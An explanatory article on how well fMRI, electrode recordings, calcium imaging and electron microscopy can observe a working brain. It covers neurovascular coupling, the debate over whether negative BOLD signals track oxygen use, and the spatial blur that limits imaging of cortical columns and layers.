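# The resolution limits of fMRI, electrode arrays and connectomes as ways of observing a working brain

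## What must be measured to explain a working brain?

Neuroscientists study the brain in four main ways. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain of a living person or animal. Electrodes record the electrical impulses of nearby neurons. Calcium imaging uses a microscope to observe neurons containing a fluorescent sensor that brightens when they fire. Electron microscopy shows how neurons connect in a piece of dead tissue. Each method blurs or misses something, and how much that matters depends on what one wants to explain.

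### The parts and their scales

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its body is typically 10 to 20 micrometres across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Branches called dendrites receive signals, and a single long fibre, the axon, carries them away over distances from a fraction of a millimetre to about a metre. These outgoing signals are spikes, electrical impulses that last a millisecond or two. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so they differ mainly in when and how often they occur. According to estimates collected in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), some neurons fire 500 times a second, while the small granule cells of the cerebellum fire about once every two seconds. In some areas, up to 90% of the neurons of a given type may be close to silent.

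An axon meets the next neuron at a synapse. The gap there is about 20 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and a chemical signal crosses it in roughly a millisecond. A neuron may have thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on the sum of the signals arriving through them. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and these changes can last from seconds to years. Most neuroscientists think such changes are the main basis of memory.

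Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, spread beyond single synapses and change how readily populations of neurons respond, usually over seconds to hours. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) links neuromodulation to arousal, attention and memory, and describes its effects as slow. Brain areas, such as the primary visual cortex, are the largest scale. They span millimetres to centimetres, and the neurons in each area share a pattern of connections and, at least roughly, a function.

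Marblestone and colleagues give the density of mouse cortex as 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or one neuron in every cube 22 micrometres wide. Each cubic millimetre also holds close to a billion synapses. A whole mouse brain has about 75 million neurons. The usual figure for humans is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that it is based on only four brains, all male. The only other full count he could find, of five female brains, averaged 67 billion, and the two sets of counts did not overlap. He concludes that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

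How much would a complete record of activity hold? Marblestone and colleagues sample every neuron once a millisecond, because spike timing at that precision may matter to how networks compute and learn, and note one bit each time: spike or no spike. For a mouse that makes 75 billion bits a second. Most of those bits would be zeros, so the record would compress well. If a neuron fires with probability p in each sampling interval, and there are f intervals a second, its spike train carries about

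H = f × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits a second, provided that the intervals are independent. At five spikes a second (p = 0.005, f = 1,000) H is 45 bits, against 1,000 in the raw record. And this is the bill for spikes alone. A perfect record of them would not directly give the strength of a single synapse, or the amount of dopamine around it.

### Five properties of a measurement

Spatial resolution is the smallest distance at which a method can distinguish two sources of signal. Temporal resolution is the shortest interval at which it can distinguish two events. Coverage is the share of the system's parts that the method observes, either at once or pooled over many sessions and animals. A study that reports 30,000 neurons may have recorded only a small fraction of them at any one time, in which case it cannot show how most of them varied together from moment to moment.

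Invasiveness is what a method does to the tissue, which can include surgery, foreign genes, displaced volume, heat or death. Marblestone and colleagues assume that a recording device should take up no more than 1% of the brain's volume and warm it by no more than about 2 °C, though they call the volume limit a first guess. Directness is the number of steps between the recorded quantity and the neural event of interest. An electrode measures the voltage that a spike produces, whereas an fMRI scanner measures the change in blood that follows neural activity.

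A method can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose that a group of neurons fires a burst, falls silent, and fires again half a second later. According to The Transmitter's *Functional MRI can do more than you think*, scanners can now image a whole brain in under 300 milliseconds, so the two bursts would fall in different images. But the images show a blood response, which, according to Evans's *Basic tradeoffs and constraints in fMRI methodology and applications*, has a delay of four to six seconds and lasts about as long. The response to each burst therefore spreads over a dozen or more images, and the two responses merge despite the frequent sampling. An electrode among the same neurons would easily separate the bursts by recording individual spikes, but it would record only a handful of cells and would not show what the rest of the brain was doing.

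### Four ways of recording

Most fMRI records the BOLD (blood-oxygenation-level-dependent) signal, which arises because active tissue receives more oxygenated blood than it uses. The method needs no surgery. It divides the brain into voxels, small boxes of tissue that each give one value. Evans puts the average voxel at 55 cubic millimetres and 5.5 million neurons. That count assumes that neurons are about as dense as in mouse cortex. Human cortex is sparser, so one or two million may be closer. The newest scans that The Transmitter describes have voxels under half a millimetre wide, and even these hold thousands of neurons.

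Electrodes measure voltage in the fluid outside cells. Many laboratories now use silicon probes, which are thin shanks with many electrodes along them. The shank of the widely used Neuropixels probe measures 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*). An electrode picks up different activity depending on which part of the voltage signal is read. Logothetis distinguishes the spikes of single neurons next to the tip, the mixed spikes of small populations within 100 to 300 micrometres, and slower signals from as far as 3 millimetres away. To tell neurons apart in a voltage trace, researchers have to sort the spikes by cell.

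Calcium imaging films neurons that glow when they are active. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and researchers give the cells a fluorescent sensor, usually a protein of the GCaMP family, that brightens as it binds calcium. They film through a thinned skull, a glass window or the body of a transparent animal. The method separates individual cells and can follow a great many. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* reports that *light beads microscopy*, which spreads laser pulses over many depths almost at once, reached about a million neurons in a volume of 5.4 by 6 by 0.5 millimetres. Urai and colleagues estimate that this is a tenth of the mouse's cortex. It is a little over 1% of the neurons in the mouse's brain.

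The main weakness of calcium imaging is its time resolution. Sensors have become much faster. *Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models* measured how long the signal took to rise after a spike, and found 18 milliseconds for the older GCaMP6f and 3 for the newer jGCaMP8f. But the signal fades far more slowly than it rises. According to *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks*, single spikes no longer stand out clearly when they are less than about one second apart, although algorithms can recover some of what the decay hides. The microscope's frame rate also limits time resolution. Films of the whole brain of a roundworm or a larval zebrafish run at one to three frames a second, too slow to show which of two neurons fired first if they fired 10 milliseconds apart.

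Electron microscopy uses electrons instead of light and resolves details a few nanometres across, enough to show individual synapses. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, which kills it, then image it in very thin layers and trace each neuron from one layer to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and the number or size of their synapses.

| | fMRI | Electrodes | Calcium imaging | Electron microscopy |
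|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial resolution | Millimetres | Single neurons near the tip | Single neurons | Nanometres |
| Temporal resolution | Seconds | Under a millisecond | Tens of milliseconds to about a second | None: one frozen state |
| Coverage | Whole brain, with thousands to millions of neurons per voxel | Hundreds to thousands of neurons | Up to about a million neurons in a mouse; most neurons in some tiny animals | Whole brains of tiny animals; small pieces of mammalian brains |
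| Invasiveness | No surgery | Surgery; displaces some tissue | Foreign gene or dye, often a window in the skull | Kills the tissue |
| Directness | Indirect, through blood | Direct, through voltage | One step removed, through calcium | Direct for structure; no activity |

No instrument does well on every measure. In practice, the measurements are also split between laboratories. Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon (2014) describe one group that records spikes from an array of neurons without knowing their types or connections, and another that reconstructs the wiring of the same circuit without having recorded from it.

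Sejnowski and colleagues also mapped the field's methods by the sizes and durations each can handle, and marked which ones measure and which perturb, meaning that they deliberately change part of the system. Brain lesions and optogenetics (switching neurons on or off with light) both perturb. The four methods in the table only measure, which limits what anyone can claim from them, however fine their resolution becomes.

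### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim about a part of the brain is that it is active during some task. A stronger claim is that its activity carries information about X, such as a stimulus or a choice. Researchers test this by decoding, which means trying to predict X from the recording alone and checking whether they do better than chance. To show that the activity is needed for behaviour Y, they have to silence or remove it and find that Y is impaired. The strongest claim is a mechanism, which is a description of the parts involved and how they act on one another, and in what order, to produce Y.

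An experiment on the medicinal leech, described by Urai and colleagues, covers much of this range. A leech touched on the skin may swim or crawl away. The experimenters removed the animal's nervous system and recorded about 150 of its neurons while stimulating it. The cells' responses showed where activity occurred. The experimenters then found a weighted combination of the neurons' activity that differed between swimming and crawling and predicted the choice earlier than any single neuron did, so the population carried information about the coming behaviour. One of the cells that contributed strongly to this combination could bias the system towards crawling when they stimulated it electrically.

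That last result shows causation, which recording alone could not have done. It doesn't show that the cell is necessary for crawling. Several cells may be able to push the leech towards crawling, and only silencing this one would show whether the leech crawls without it. Even if the cell proved necessary, that would not explain the mechanism. Cutting the optic nerve ends reading, for example, but the optic nerve doesn't do the reading. A full explanation for the leech would have to describe how the touch reaches the deciding cells, what makes one pattern of activity prevail over the other, and how that pattern drives the muscles.

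Recordings alone often fit several mechanisms equally well. In a popular model of decision-making, the brain adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Some neurons' firing ramps up before a choice, which looks like this running total. Urai and colleagues point out that the same ramp can come from a mixture of responses to the stimulus and to the animal's own movements, or from averaging signals that do not ramp individually. The ramp may well predict the choice, but a sharper recording of it alone would not show whether it is a sum of evidence.

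### What an explanation contains

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and died in 1980, proposed that any information-processing system can be explained at three levels, a scheme the field still uses. The first level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the problem to solve, the second covers the algorithm it uses, and the third covers how physical parts implement that algorithm. A shop till, for example, solves the problem of addition, because that is how prices combine into a bill. It might add the digits from right to left and carry, and either cogwheels or transistors could implement that algorithm.

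Marr thought that the levels were only loosely connected, and that studying neurons alone would explain vision about as well as studying feathers alone would explain flight. Not everyone accepts that a brain can be divided so neatly into levels, and Urai and colleagues describe a lively debate over what counts as an explanation in neuroscience. In Marr's scheme, all four methods in the table provide facts about the implementation. The problem and the algorithm are hypotheses that a scientist uses to interpret those facts, with help from the system's behaviour.

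The resolution of a measurement determines how well it can distinguish between algorithms. For example, a mechanical till that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up stored sums would print the same bill. An observer who could only feel which part of the case grew warm would learn where the adding happens, but not which method the machine uses. An observer who could follow individual wheels, in order, through a single sum could probably identify the method, as long as they already suspected that the machine was adding.

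## What does the fMRI signal measure?

An fMRI scanner detects a magnetic property of blood. Researchers infer neural activity from it by reasoning backwards through neurovascular coupling, the chain of events by which active tissue changes its own blood supply. This coupling has been reliable enough to support about three decades of brain mapping. But any step in the chain can fail, and a December 2025 paper started a debate about how often one of them does.

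### From synapses to the scanner

Energy use is the first link between neural activity and the fMRI signal. When a signal crosses a synapse, ions flow through the membrane of the receiving neuron, which then uses energy to pump them back. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that this synaptic activity uses more oxygen than spikes do. A region's energy use therefore depends mostly on the signals its neurons receive, including those from each other, and less on the spikes they send elsewhere. Inhibitory synapses, which make a neuron less likely to fire, also use energy.

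Next, neurons and support cells called astrocytes release substances that relax the walls of small arteries, which dilate within about a second. The amount of extra blood that arrives depends on which cells are active, the state of the vessels, and the tissue's need for energy. *Modality-specific neurovascular coupling via layer-segregated arteriole networks* (Malescot et al., 2026) reports that touch and pain evoked similar net neuronal activity but very different blood responses. Drugs can also alter neurovascular coupling, the link between neuronal activity and blood flow. The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* describes a study in mice in which the hallucinogen DOI changed this coupling differently in different brain regions. Scans before and after such a drug could therefore differ even where neuronal activity is unchanged.

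The extra blood then brings more oxygen than the tissue uses. Fox and Raichle showed this in 1986 with positron emission tomography (PET), which follows radioactive tracers through the body. They stimulated volunteers' fingers and found that blood flow in the corresponding cortex rose much more than oxygen use did. Slides from NIMH (2016), the US National Institute of Mental Health, give the result: the share of oxygen that the tissue took from the blood fell by 19%. Fick's principle connects these quantities:

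oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × extraction fraction

The extraction fraction is the share of delivered oxygen that the tissue removes. If blood flow rises by 6% and oxygen use by 3%, the extraction fraction falls to 1.03/1.06, or about 97%, of its earlier value.

When haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, gives up its oxygen, it becomes deoxyhaemoglobin, which disturbs the surrounding magnetic field. The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains that this makes nearby hydrogen nuclei fall out of step faster, which weakens the signal. The signal becomes stronger when fresh blood flushes out some of the deoxyhaemoglobin. A commentary on Alzforum, a website about Alzheimer's research, points out that MRI detects the deoxyhaemoglobin but practically none of the oxygen itself.

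A fall in deoxyhaemoglobin has the same effect on the signal whatever caused it. Holding one's breath, for example, raises carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the brain. *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks* cites experiments suggesting that purely vascular signals can reproduce the networks that fMRI typically shows in people at rest. The networks may still be real, because blood vessels and neurons could be organised similarly. But correlated BOLD signals alone are weak evidence that the neurons in two regions communicate.

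### Recording neurons and blood at once

Researchers can test the link between neural activity and the fMRI signal by recording both at once. Logothetis and his colleagues did this in 2001, using electrodes in the visual system of anaesthetised monkeys while scanning the animals with fMRI. Goense and Logothetis later did the same in alert monkeys.

The researchers separated the voltage at each electrode by frequency. The fast part, above about 500 hertz, contains the spikes of nearby neurons and better reflects a region's output. The slow part, below about 250 hertz, is called the local field potential. It comes mainly from currents around synapses, so it better reflects a region's input and internal processing.

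Both spiking and the local field potential correlated with the BOLD response. According to Logothetis, the local field potential predicted it somewhat better, but the decisive evidence for him was that spiking was sometimes entirely absent while the stimulus still strongly changed the local field potential. The BOLD response in those cases was as large as usual. Other groups have found similar separations between the two signals with other techniques. Logothetis concludes that the BOLD response reflects the input to a region and the processing inside it, rather than the output of its pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons that carry most signals from one cortical area to another.

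These experiments show that a region can produce a full BOLD response without local spikes. BOLD and spiking are still related, since a region's input and output often rise together. Even a response without local spikes usually means that neurons elsewhere fired and sent input to the region. But an "active" area on an fMRI map may have received a signal without sending any output.

### Why opposite events can look alike

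Sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, but thalamic synapses make up less than 5% of the synapses on pyramidal cells across the depth of the cortex. Nearly all the others come from other pyramidal cells, which excite one another in loops. Inhibitory neurons keep the loops from running out of control. Logothetis argues that it is therefore badly misleading to think of the cortex as a relay that takes in sensory signals and sends out a processed version. The cortex's output depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition, and both use energy.

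If excitation and inhibition increase in proportion, the pyramidal cells may spike no more than before, while the extra synaptic activity raises energy use and blood flow. The BOLD signal then goes up, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an increase in firing. Energy use can rise even when firing drops. In the lateral superior olive, part of the cat's brainstem, inhibition reduced spiking but raised metabolism. Prolonged stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, likewise suppressed the hippocampus's pyramidal cells and raised metabolism there.

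Neuromodulators can also shift excitation and inhibition together over a wide area, which Logothetis expects to strongly affect blood flow. This matters most when only a few neurons represent what is being studied. If one task is more arousing than another, the change in arousal may affect far more cells than the difference in content, and the fMRI map may mostly show the change in arousal.

Logothetis concludes that the main limits of fMRI have neural origins and that more powerful scanners are unlikely to remove them. It is hard to tell from the signal whether activity reflects a region's specific processing or neuromodulation, or whether it comes from sensory input or feedback from other parts of the cortex. Excitation and inhibition may also produce similar signals. The signal's size is a poor measure for comparing regions, or tasks within a region, because it depends on how many neurons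 are active. His argument seems right for all these ambiguities, because a sharper image of the blood cannot distinguish patterns of neural activity that affect the blood in the same way. Better experimental design can help, for instance by matching tasks for arousal, and Logothetis partly attributes the problem to protocols that ignore how the cortex is organised.

### When the signal falls

The BOLD signal has no natural zero, so researchers compare it between conditions. They call the response negative where the signal is lower during the task than during the comparison condition. The obvious interpretation is that the neurons there became less active.

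Experiments in the monkey's primary visual cortex found that neurons spiked less where the BOLD response was negative. But the effect of inhibition on the BOLD signal depends on where in the circuit it acts. If inhibition blocks the weak input at an early stage, the excitatory loops lose their drive, energy use falls, and a negative response is likely. If it stops only the output of the pyramidal cells, the input and local processing continue, and the BOLD signal may even rise. A region's output can therefore fall without a negative response. A newer claim is that a region can also show a negative response while using more oxygen.

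### Does oxygen use follow the signal?

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues scanned 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic, recalled events from their own lives, performed an easy control task or rested (*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, preprint 2023, Nature Neuroscience, December 2025). They measured the BOLD signal, and also measured blood flow by magnetically labelling blood on its way into the brain. They estimated the extraction fraction from magnetic properties of the tissue and from its blood volume, which they measured with an injected contrast agent. They then used Fick's principle to estimate oxygen use in each voxel.

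Averaged over voxels with a positive response to arithmetic, the results matched textbook predictions. The BOLD signal rose by 0.37%, blood flow by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. In voxels with a negative response, the BOLD signal fell by 0.26%, but blood flow and oxygen use hardly changed on average. In single voxels, Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the BOLD signal in 31% of the positive ones and 66% of the negative ones. Across tasks, the figure was about 40%.

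In some voxels, the fMRI signal rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic, but estimated oxygen use rose during both, by 3.5% and 1.7%. Blood flow rose by 5.9% during the memory task and fell by 0.5% during arithmetic. From the fMRI signal alone, researchers would normally conclude that remembering activated these voxels and calculating suppressed them. Epp and colleagues think that such voxels meet the extra demand by taking more oxygen out of roughly the same amount of blood. In their data, the voxels with opposing responses also extracted less oxygen to begin with, which would leave more in reserve.

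The BOLD signal can fall when oxygen use rises, if blood flow rises too little. Epp and colleagues give an example from a standard model of the BOLD response, in which oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by only 5%. By Fick's principle, the extraction fraction then rises to 1.23/1.05, or 117% of its earlier value. The blood carries more deoxyhaemoglobin, and the model predicts a 1.3% fall in the BOLD signal. If flow had risen by 50%, the extraction fraction would have fallen to 82% of its earlier value and the signal would have risen. It is still unclear how often oxygen use rises proportionally more than flow in real brains.

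The Technical University of Munich, where the team did the research, announced that "40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity" (TUM, 2025). This overstates the result. The figure applies only to voxels with a significant BOLD response, and it compares the BOLD signal with a modelled estimate of oxygen use. The team did not record from neurons.

### How noise can reverse a sign

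The main objection is that the estimates of oxygen use are too noisy to show whether it rose or fell. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (Goltermann et al., 2026) cites a simulation by the neuroscientist Alexander Huth. He took effect sizes from the original study, assumed that BOLD and oxygen use always changed in the same direction, and added moderate noise. In about 40% of the simulated voxels, the two still appeared to change in opposite directions.

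If oxygen use in a voxel rises, but the typical error in the estimated change is four times as large as the rise, the estimate will have the wrong sign 40% of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

Goltermann and colleagues also give the example of an invented voxel in which, on average, the BOLD signal rises by 0.5% and oxygen use falls by 5%. Epp and colleagues' method would count the two changes as opposed. But the change in oxygen use ranges from a fall of 50% to a rise of 40% across participants. With 38 participants and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which would fit such a range, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −13% to +3%, so the data are compatible with a considerable fall, no change or a small rise. The minus sign alone is therefore not good evidence of a fall, and using the median instead would not help. Noise can also create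 false agreement. In a second invented voxel, both averages are positive although 22 of 40 participants show opposite signs.

Goltermann and colleagues reanalysed the real data for arithmetic against the control task, using the 38 participants with complete data. When they compared averages, as the original study had done, they too found opposite signs in about 35% of responding voxels. They then classified only the voxels in which the change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero.

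| | Same direction as BOLD | Opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responding voxels | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Positive BOLD response | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Negative BOLD response | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Nearly all the positive responses that could be classified had the same sign as the change in oxygen use. Among the negative responses, opposite signs outnumbered matching ones by more than eight to one.

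eLife's assessment calls the reanalysis important and its case convincing. The two reviewers were favourable too, but one of them objected that it treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. In the 77.2% of voxels without a significant change, oxygen use may really have stayed the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a change. If it really stayed the same while the BOLD signal rose, that would be a puzzle in its own right, and it would hardly support the usual interpretation. The other reviewer asked whether the reanalysis had found fewer opposing voxels partly because it selected and processed the data differently. eLife has published the paper with these reviews but without a revision.

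Random noise also doesn't easily explain the disagreement among negative responses. If BOLD and oxygen use truly move together, and the errors are symmetrical and independent from voxel to voxel, noise can raise the apparent rate of disagreement towards 50% but not beyond it. Epp and colleagues found 66% for arithmetic against the control task, and 52% and 54% in their other two comparisons. So either some of the disagreement is real or the estimates are biased.

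The way Epp and colleagues calculated the change in oxygen use may well have introduced a bias. To reduce noise, they used the BOLD signal to estimate the change in extraction, so a positive BOLD response gives a lower extraction fraction. If the scan also fails to detect the increase in flow, multiplying extraction by flow gives a fall in oxygen use that never happened. The second reviewer suggested that this could happen in voxels with a lot of arterial blood. The contrast agent measures all the blood in a voxel, including arterial blood, which contributes little to the BOLD signal, so the method would underestimate extraction in these voxels. The timing of the flow scan might lead it to underestimate flow as well. Together, these errors would produce both the opposite signs and the low resting extraction that Epp and colleagues interpreted as an oxygen reserve.

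Their paper partly addresses these criticisms. A replication with ten people, which used matching voxel sizes for the different scans, again found about 40% disagreement. Disagreement remained, at 11–29% of positive responses and 68–78% of negative ones, when they restricted the analysis to voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use, or left out those with a large contribution from blood vessels. These checks deal with some sources of noise, but they all rely on the same basic method of estimating oxygen use, so they can't rule out a bias in that method.

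Despite their different headline figures, both analyses found that positive responses are more trustworthy than negative ones, although they differ greatly on how often positive responses mislead. The doubt about negative responses doesn't depend only on this dataset, since Goltermann and colleagues cite two earlier studies that combined PET with fMRI and also found that negative BOLD responses did not always match changes in metabolism. The claim that 40% of responses have the wrong sign looks unsupported, but a negative response alone is weak evidence that the tissue used less oxygen.

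Epp and colleagues recommend measuring oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal, and TUM hopes that this will eventually lead to maps of the energy the brain uses to process information. If the noise can be reduced, such maps would remove much of the uncertainty about blood flow. They would not remove the ambiguity that Logothetis described, because inhibition also uses oxygen, so a region could appear to be working harder even if its output neurons had stopped firing.

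## How finely can non-invasive imaging separate places and moments?

Even where blood flow follows neural activity reliably, it responds late, and some of the oxygen change appears in veins downstream of the active neurons. Both effects come from the vessels, so a scanner can take images finer in space and time than the signal it records. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which record the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the head, avoid the delay but locate the activity with much less certainty.

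### Voxels and blur

*Of mice and men* puts the density of human temporal cortex at about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, less than a fifth of the figure for the same region in mice. Multiplying by the volume of a voxel gives the number of neurons in it:

| Voxel width | Volume | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm, common in ordinary studies | 27 mm³ | about 694,000 |
| 0.8 mm, common in high-resolution studies | 0.51 mm³ | about 13,200 |
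| 0.35 mm, at the current frontier | 0.043 mm³ | about 1,100 |

These are averages, and density varies across the human cortex, as *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* stresses. Published counts for the smallest voxels range from under 2,000 to "a few thousand".

Voxel size measures how finely the scanner divides the image, not how far the blood response spreads. The point spread function describes that spread as the blurred spot that a single point of neural activity would produce. Researchers usually report the spot's width at half its height. If the spot is 1 mm wide, a 0.35 mm voxel also picks up responses from neighbouring tissue. A 1 mm cube holds 25,700 neurons, more than twenty times as many as the voxel.

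### Why the response spreads

Much of the blur comes from veins. Blood leaving active tissue drains into venules about 10 micrometres wide. These join ascending veins of about 80 micrometres, which run straight up through the cortex into veins of 200 micrometres or more on its surface (Ramadan, in *Macrovascular contributions to resting-state fMRI signals*). The change in oxygen travels with the blood, so activity deep in the cortex can produce a signal in the layers above, and a surface vein can carry the signal sideways, away from the neurons that caused it.

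The type of scan affects how much large veins contribute to the signal. Gradient-echo scans, the usual kind in fMRI, record the full loss of signal as hydrogen nuclei near deoxyhaemoglobin fall out of step. Spin-echo scans add a second radio pulse that reverses this drift, so nuclei that have stayed in a constant field come back into step. Around a large vein, the field hardly changes over the distance a water molecule moves during the measurement, so the second pulse cancels most of the vein's effect. Around a capillary, water molecules move through stronger and weaker parts of the field, so the pulse can't bring their nuclei back into step. A spin-echo signal therefore comes more from small vessels, which lie closer to the active neurons.

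Spin echo also weakens the signal. In *Quantifying the spatial resolution of the gradient echo and spin echo BOLD*, Parkes, Schwarzbach and colleagues (2005) found that at 3 tesla (a unit of magnetic field strength; most hospital scanners use 1.5 or 3), spin echo narrowed the blur by 13% compared with gradient echo but cut the contrast-to-noise ratio at least threefold.

Stronger magnets seem to help more. The table combines the widths for weaker scanners from *Spatial specificity of the functional MRI blood oxygenation response* (Chaimow, Yacoub and colleagues) with three sets of measurements at 7 tesla. Two of those sets come from *Point spread function for gradient echo and spin echo BOLD fMRI* (Olman, Van de Moortele and Ugurbil) and *Spatio-temporal point-spread function of fMRI signal in human gray matter* (Shmuel, Yacoub and colleagues, 2007).

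| Field strength | Gradient echo | Spin echo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tesla | 3.5 mm | | Chaimow and colleagues |
| 3 tesla | 3.9 mm | 3.4 mm | Chaimow and colleagues |
| 7 tesla | 3.0 mm overall, 2.0 mm away from veins | slightly under 2 mm (preliminary) | Olman and colleagues |
| 7 tesla, large vessels excluded | 2.34 mm as fitted, probably under 2 mm | | Shmuel and colleagues |
| 7 tesla, large vessels excluded | 0.99 mm | 0.86 mm | Chaimow and colleagues (2018) |

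The magnet explains only part of the fall from nearly 4 mm to 1 mm. In most of these studies, researchers showed people stimuli at different places in the visual field and measured how sharply the response in the primary visual cortex (V1) fell off. But each V1 neuron responds to a patch of the visual field, and neighbouring neurons' patches are scattered, so the neural activity itself has blurred edges. Chaimow and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pattern built into the cortex. They also measured the difference between two conditions, which removes much of the vein signal common to both. The fairest comparison is probably by Olman and colleagues, who used 7 tesla with the same technique that had given 3.5 mm at 1.5 tesla. They still found about 3.5 mm near veins, but 2 mm elsewhere.

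Blur also depends on cortical depth. In four people at 7 tesla, Fracasso, Dumoulin and Petridou (2021), in *Point-spread function of the BOLD response across columns and cortical depth*, measured a blur of 1.78 mm near the surface of the cortex and 0.83 mm near the white matter. *Spatial specificity of the functional gradient echo and spin echo BOLD signal* found that spin-echo scans were slightly but consistently sharper than gradient-echo scans at 7 tesla, but both became less sharp towards the surface. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *Examination of draining vein contributions in GE- and SE-EPI BOLD*, concludes that the drawbacks of standard spin-echo scans outweigh the expected benefits.

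### How much of a fine pattern survives

V1 contains fine patterns that make a good test. Ocular dominance columns are alternating stripes of neurons that respond more to the left eye or to the right. In humans one pair of stripes takes up roughly 2 mm. Suppose that activity varies smoothly across the stripes as a wave with period P, and that the blur is a bell curve with width F at half height. The blurred wave keeps its period, but only a fraction of its contrast remains:

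contrast remaining = exp(−π²F² / (4 ln 2 × P²))

When the period P is 2 mm, a blur of 1 mm leaves 41% of the contrast and a blur of 2 mm leaves 3%. Simulations by Shmuel and colleagues gave a similar result, with 4% of the contrast left when the blur was as wide as one period. A blur of 3.9 mm, the gradient-echo figure for 3 tesla, would leave about a millionth.

Smaller voxels improve contrast only modestly. A voxel of width W that is lined up with stripes of period P averages over part of the wave, which multiplies the contrast by sin(πW/P)/(πW/P). That factor is 76% for 0.8 mm voxels and 95% for 0.35 mm voxels. With a blur of 1 mm, shrinking the voxels from 0.8 mm to 0.35 mm raises the remaining contrast only from 31% to 39%, unless it also reduces the blur.

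The calculation fits researchers' success in mapping ocular dominance columns. *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI* mapped them in people at 7 tesla by comparing stimulation of the left and right eyes. Orientation columns, groups of V1 neurons that prefer lines of the same tilt, are harder to map because they are thought to be finer. If their pattern repeated every 1 mm, a 1 mm blur would leave only 3% of its contrast.

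In *Orientation columns in V1 cannot be detected with fMRI*, Olman (2025) looked for these columns with 0.6 mm voxels. She scanned 16 people while they viewed gratings at eight orientations, and got good data from 13. The visual responses were strong, with about 76% of voxels in the chosen regions responding to the stimuli, but a voxel's preferred orientation in the first half of a session didn't reliably match its preference in the second half. The result is a conference poster, and it doesn't prove that no fMRI scan could find these columns. According to *Voxel-Matching NORDIC*, a working group of the US BRAIN Initiative considered voxels of 0.46 to 0.55 mm necessary for columns and layers, and Olman's were slightly larger. Still, her result is a reason for more caution than Olman, Harel and colleagues (2012) showed in *Layer-Specific fMRI Reflects Different Neuronal Computations at Different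 Depths in Human V1*, which treated it as established that high-field fMRI could show human columns.

Reports of columns outside V1 are harder to check. *Interdigitated Columnar Representation of Personal Space and Visual Space* describes patches in the parietal cortex that respond to approaching or withdrawing faces, and treats their extension through the depth of the cortex as a sign that they are columns. But ascending veins run in the same direction, so drainage alone could stretch a patch that way. Blood-volume imaging is less sensitive to draining veins, so it offers a partial check. When *Imaging the columnar functional organization of human area MT+* compared it with BOLD imaging in an area that responds to motion, only some of the columns in the example participant appeared in both maps.

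Classifiers can predict which grating a person is viewing from voxels about 3 mm wide, even though each voxel covers many orientation columns. One explanation is that every voxel contains slightly more columns of some orientations than of others, and these small biases would add up across many voxels. Another is that V1 also has a coarse map of orientation, with stronger responses to lines that point towards the centre of gaze, and large voxels can pick up this radial bias without detecting differences between columns. Olman found a reliable radial bias in the same data that showed no reliable preferences in single voxels, so the coarse map is at least easier to detect. However, *Multivoxel Pattern of Blood Oxygen Level Dependent Activity* reports that voxel patterns can be sensitive to fine-scale responses, although it calls sub-millimetre resolution "only nominal". Successful predictions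 are consistent with either explanation and don't show where any column is.

### The layers of the cortex

Human cortex is about 1 to 4.5 mm thick and has six layers. In primary sensory areas, sensory signals arrive mainly in the middle layers, while feedback from other areas ends mostly in the outer and inner ones. Imaging the layers separately could therefore help distinguish sensory input from feedback. The difficulty of telling them apart is one of the ambiguities on Logothetis's list, and perhaps the one that sharper images are most likely to reduce.

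The finest images come from a 10.5-tesla scanner at the University of Minnesota. Vizioli, Moeller and colleagues, in *Ultra-high resolution Functional and Anatomical imaging in humans at 10.5T*, used it to record human brain activity with 0.35 mm voxels. Vizioli, Dowdle and colleagues, in *Human fMRI at 10.5T*, give the BRAIN Initiative's next target as 0.01 cubic millimetres, which would require voxels about 0.2 mm wide.

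To test whether such images could pick out a single layer, the same group then showed flickering checkerboards to four people (Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*). Layer IV of V1, where most of the visual input should arrive, contains a dense band of insulated fibres called the stria of Gennari, which appears as a dark line. In all four people, the response had a local peak at this line. One of them also had a scan at 7 tesla with 0.8 mm voxels, in which neither the line nor the peak was visible. Because both the magnet and the voxel size changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

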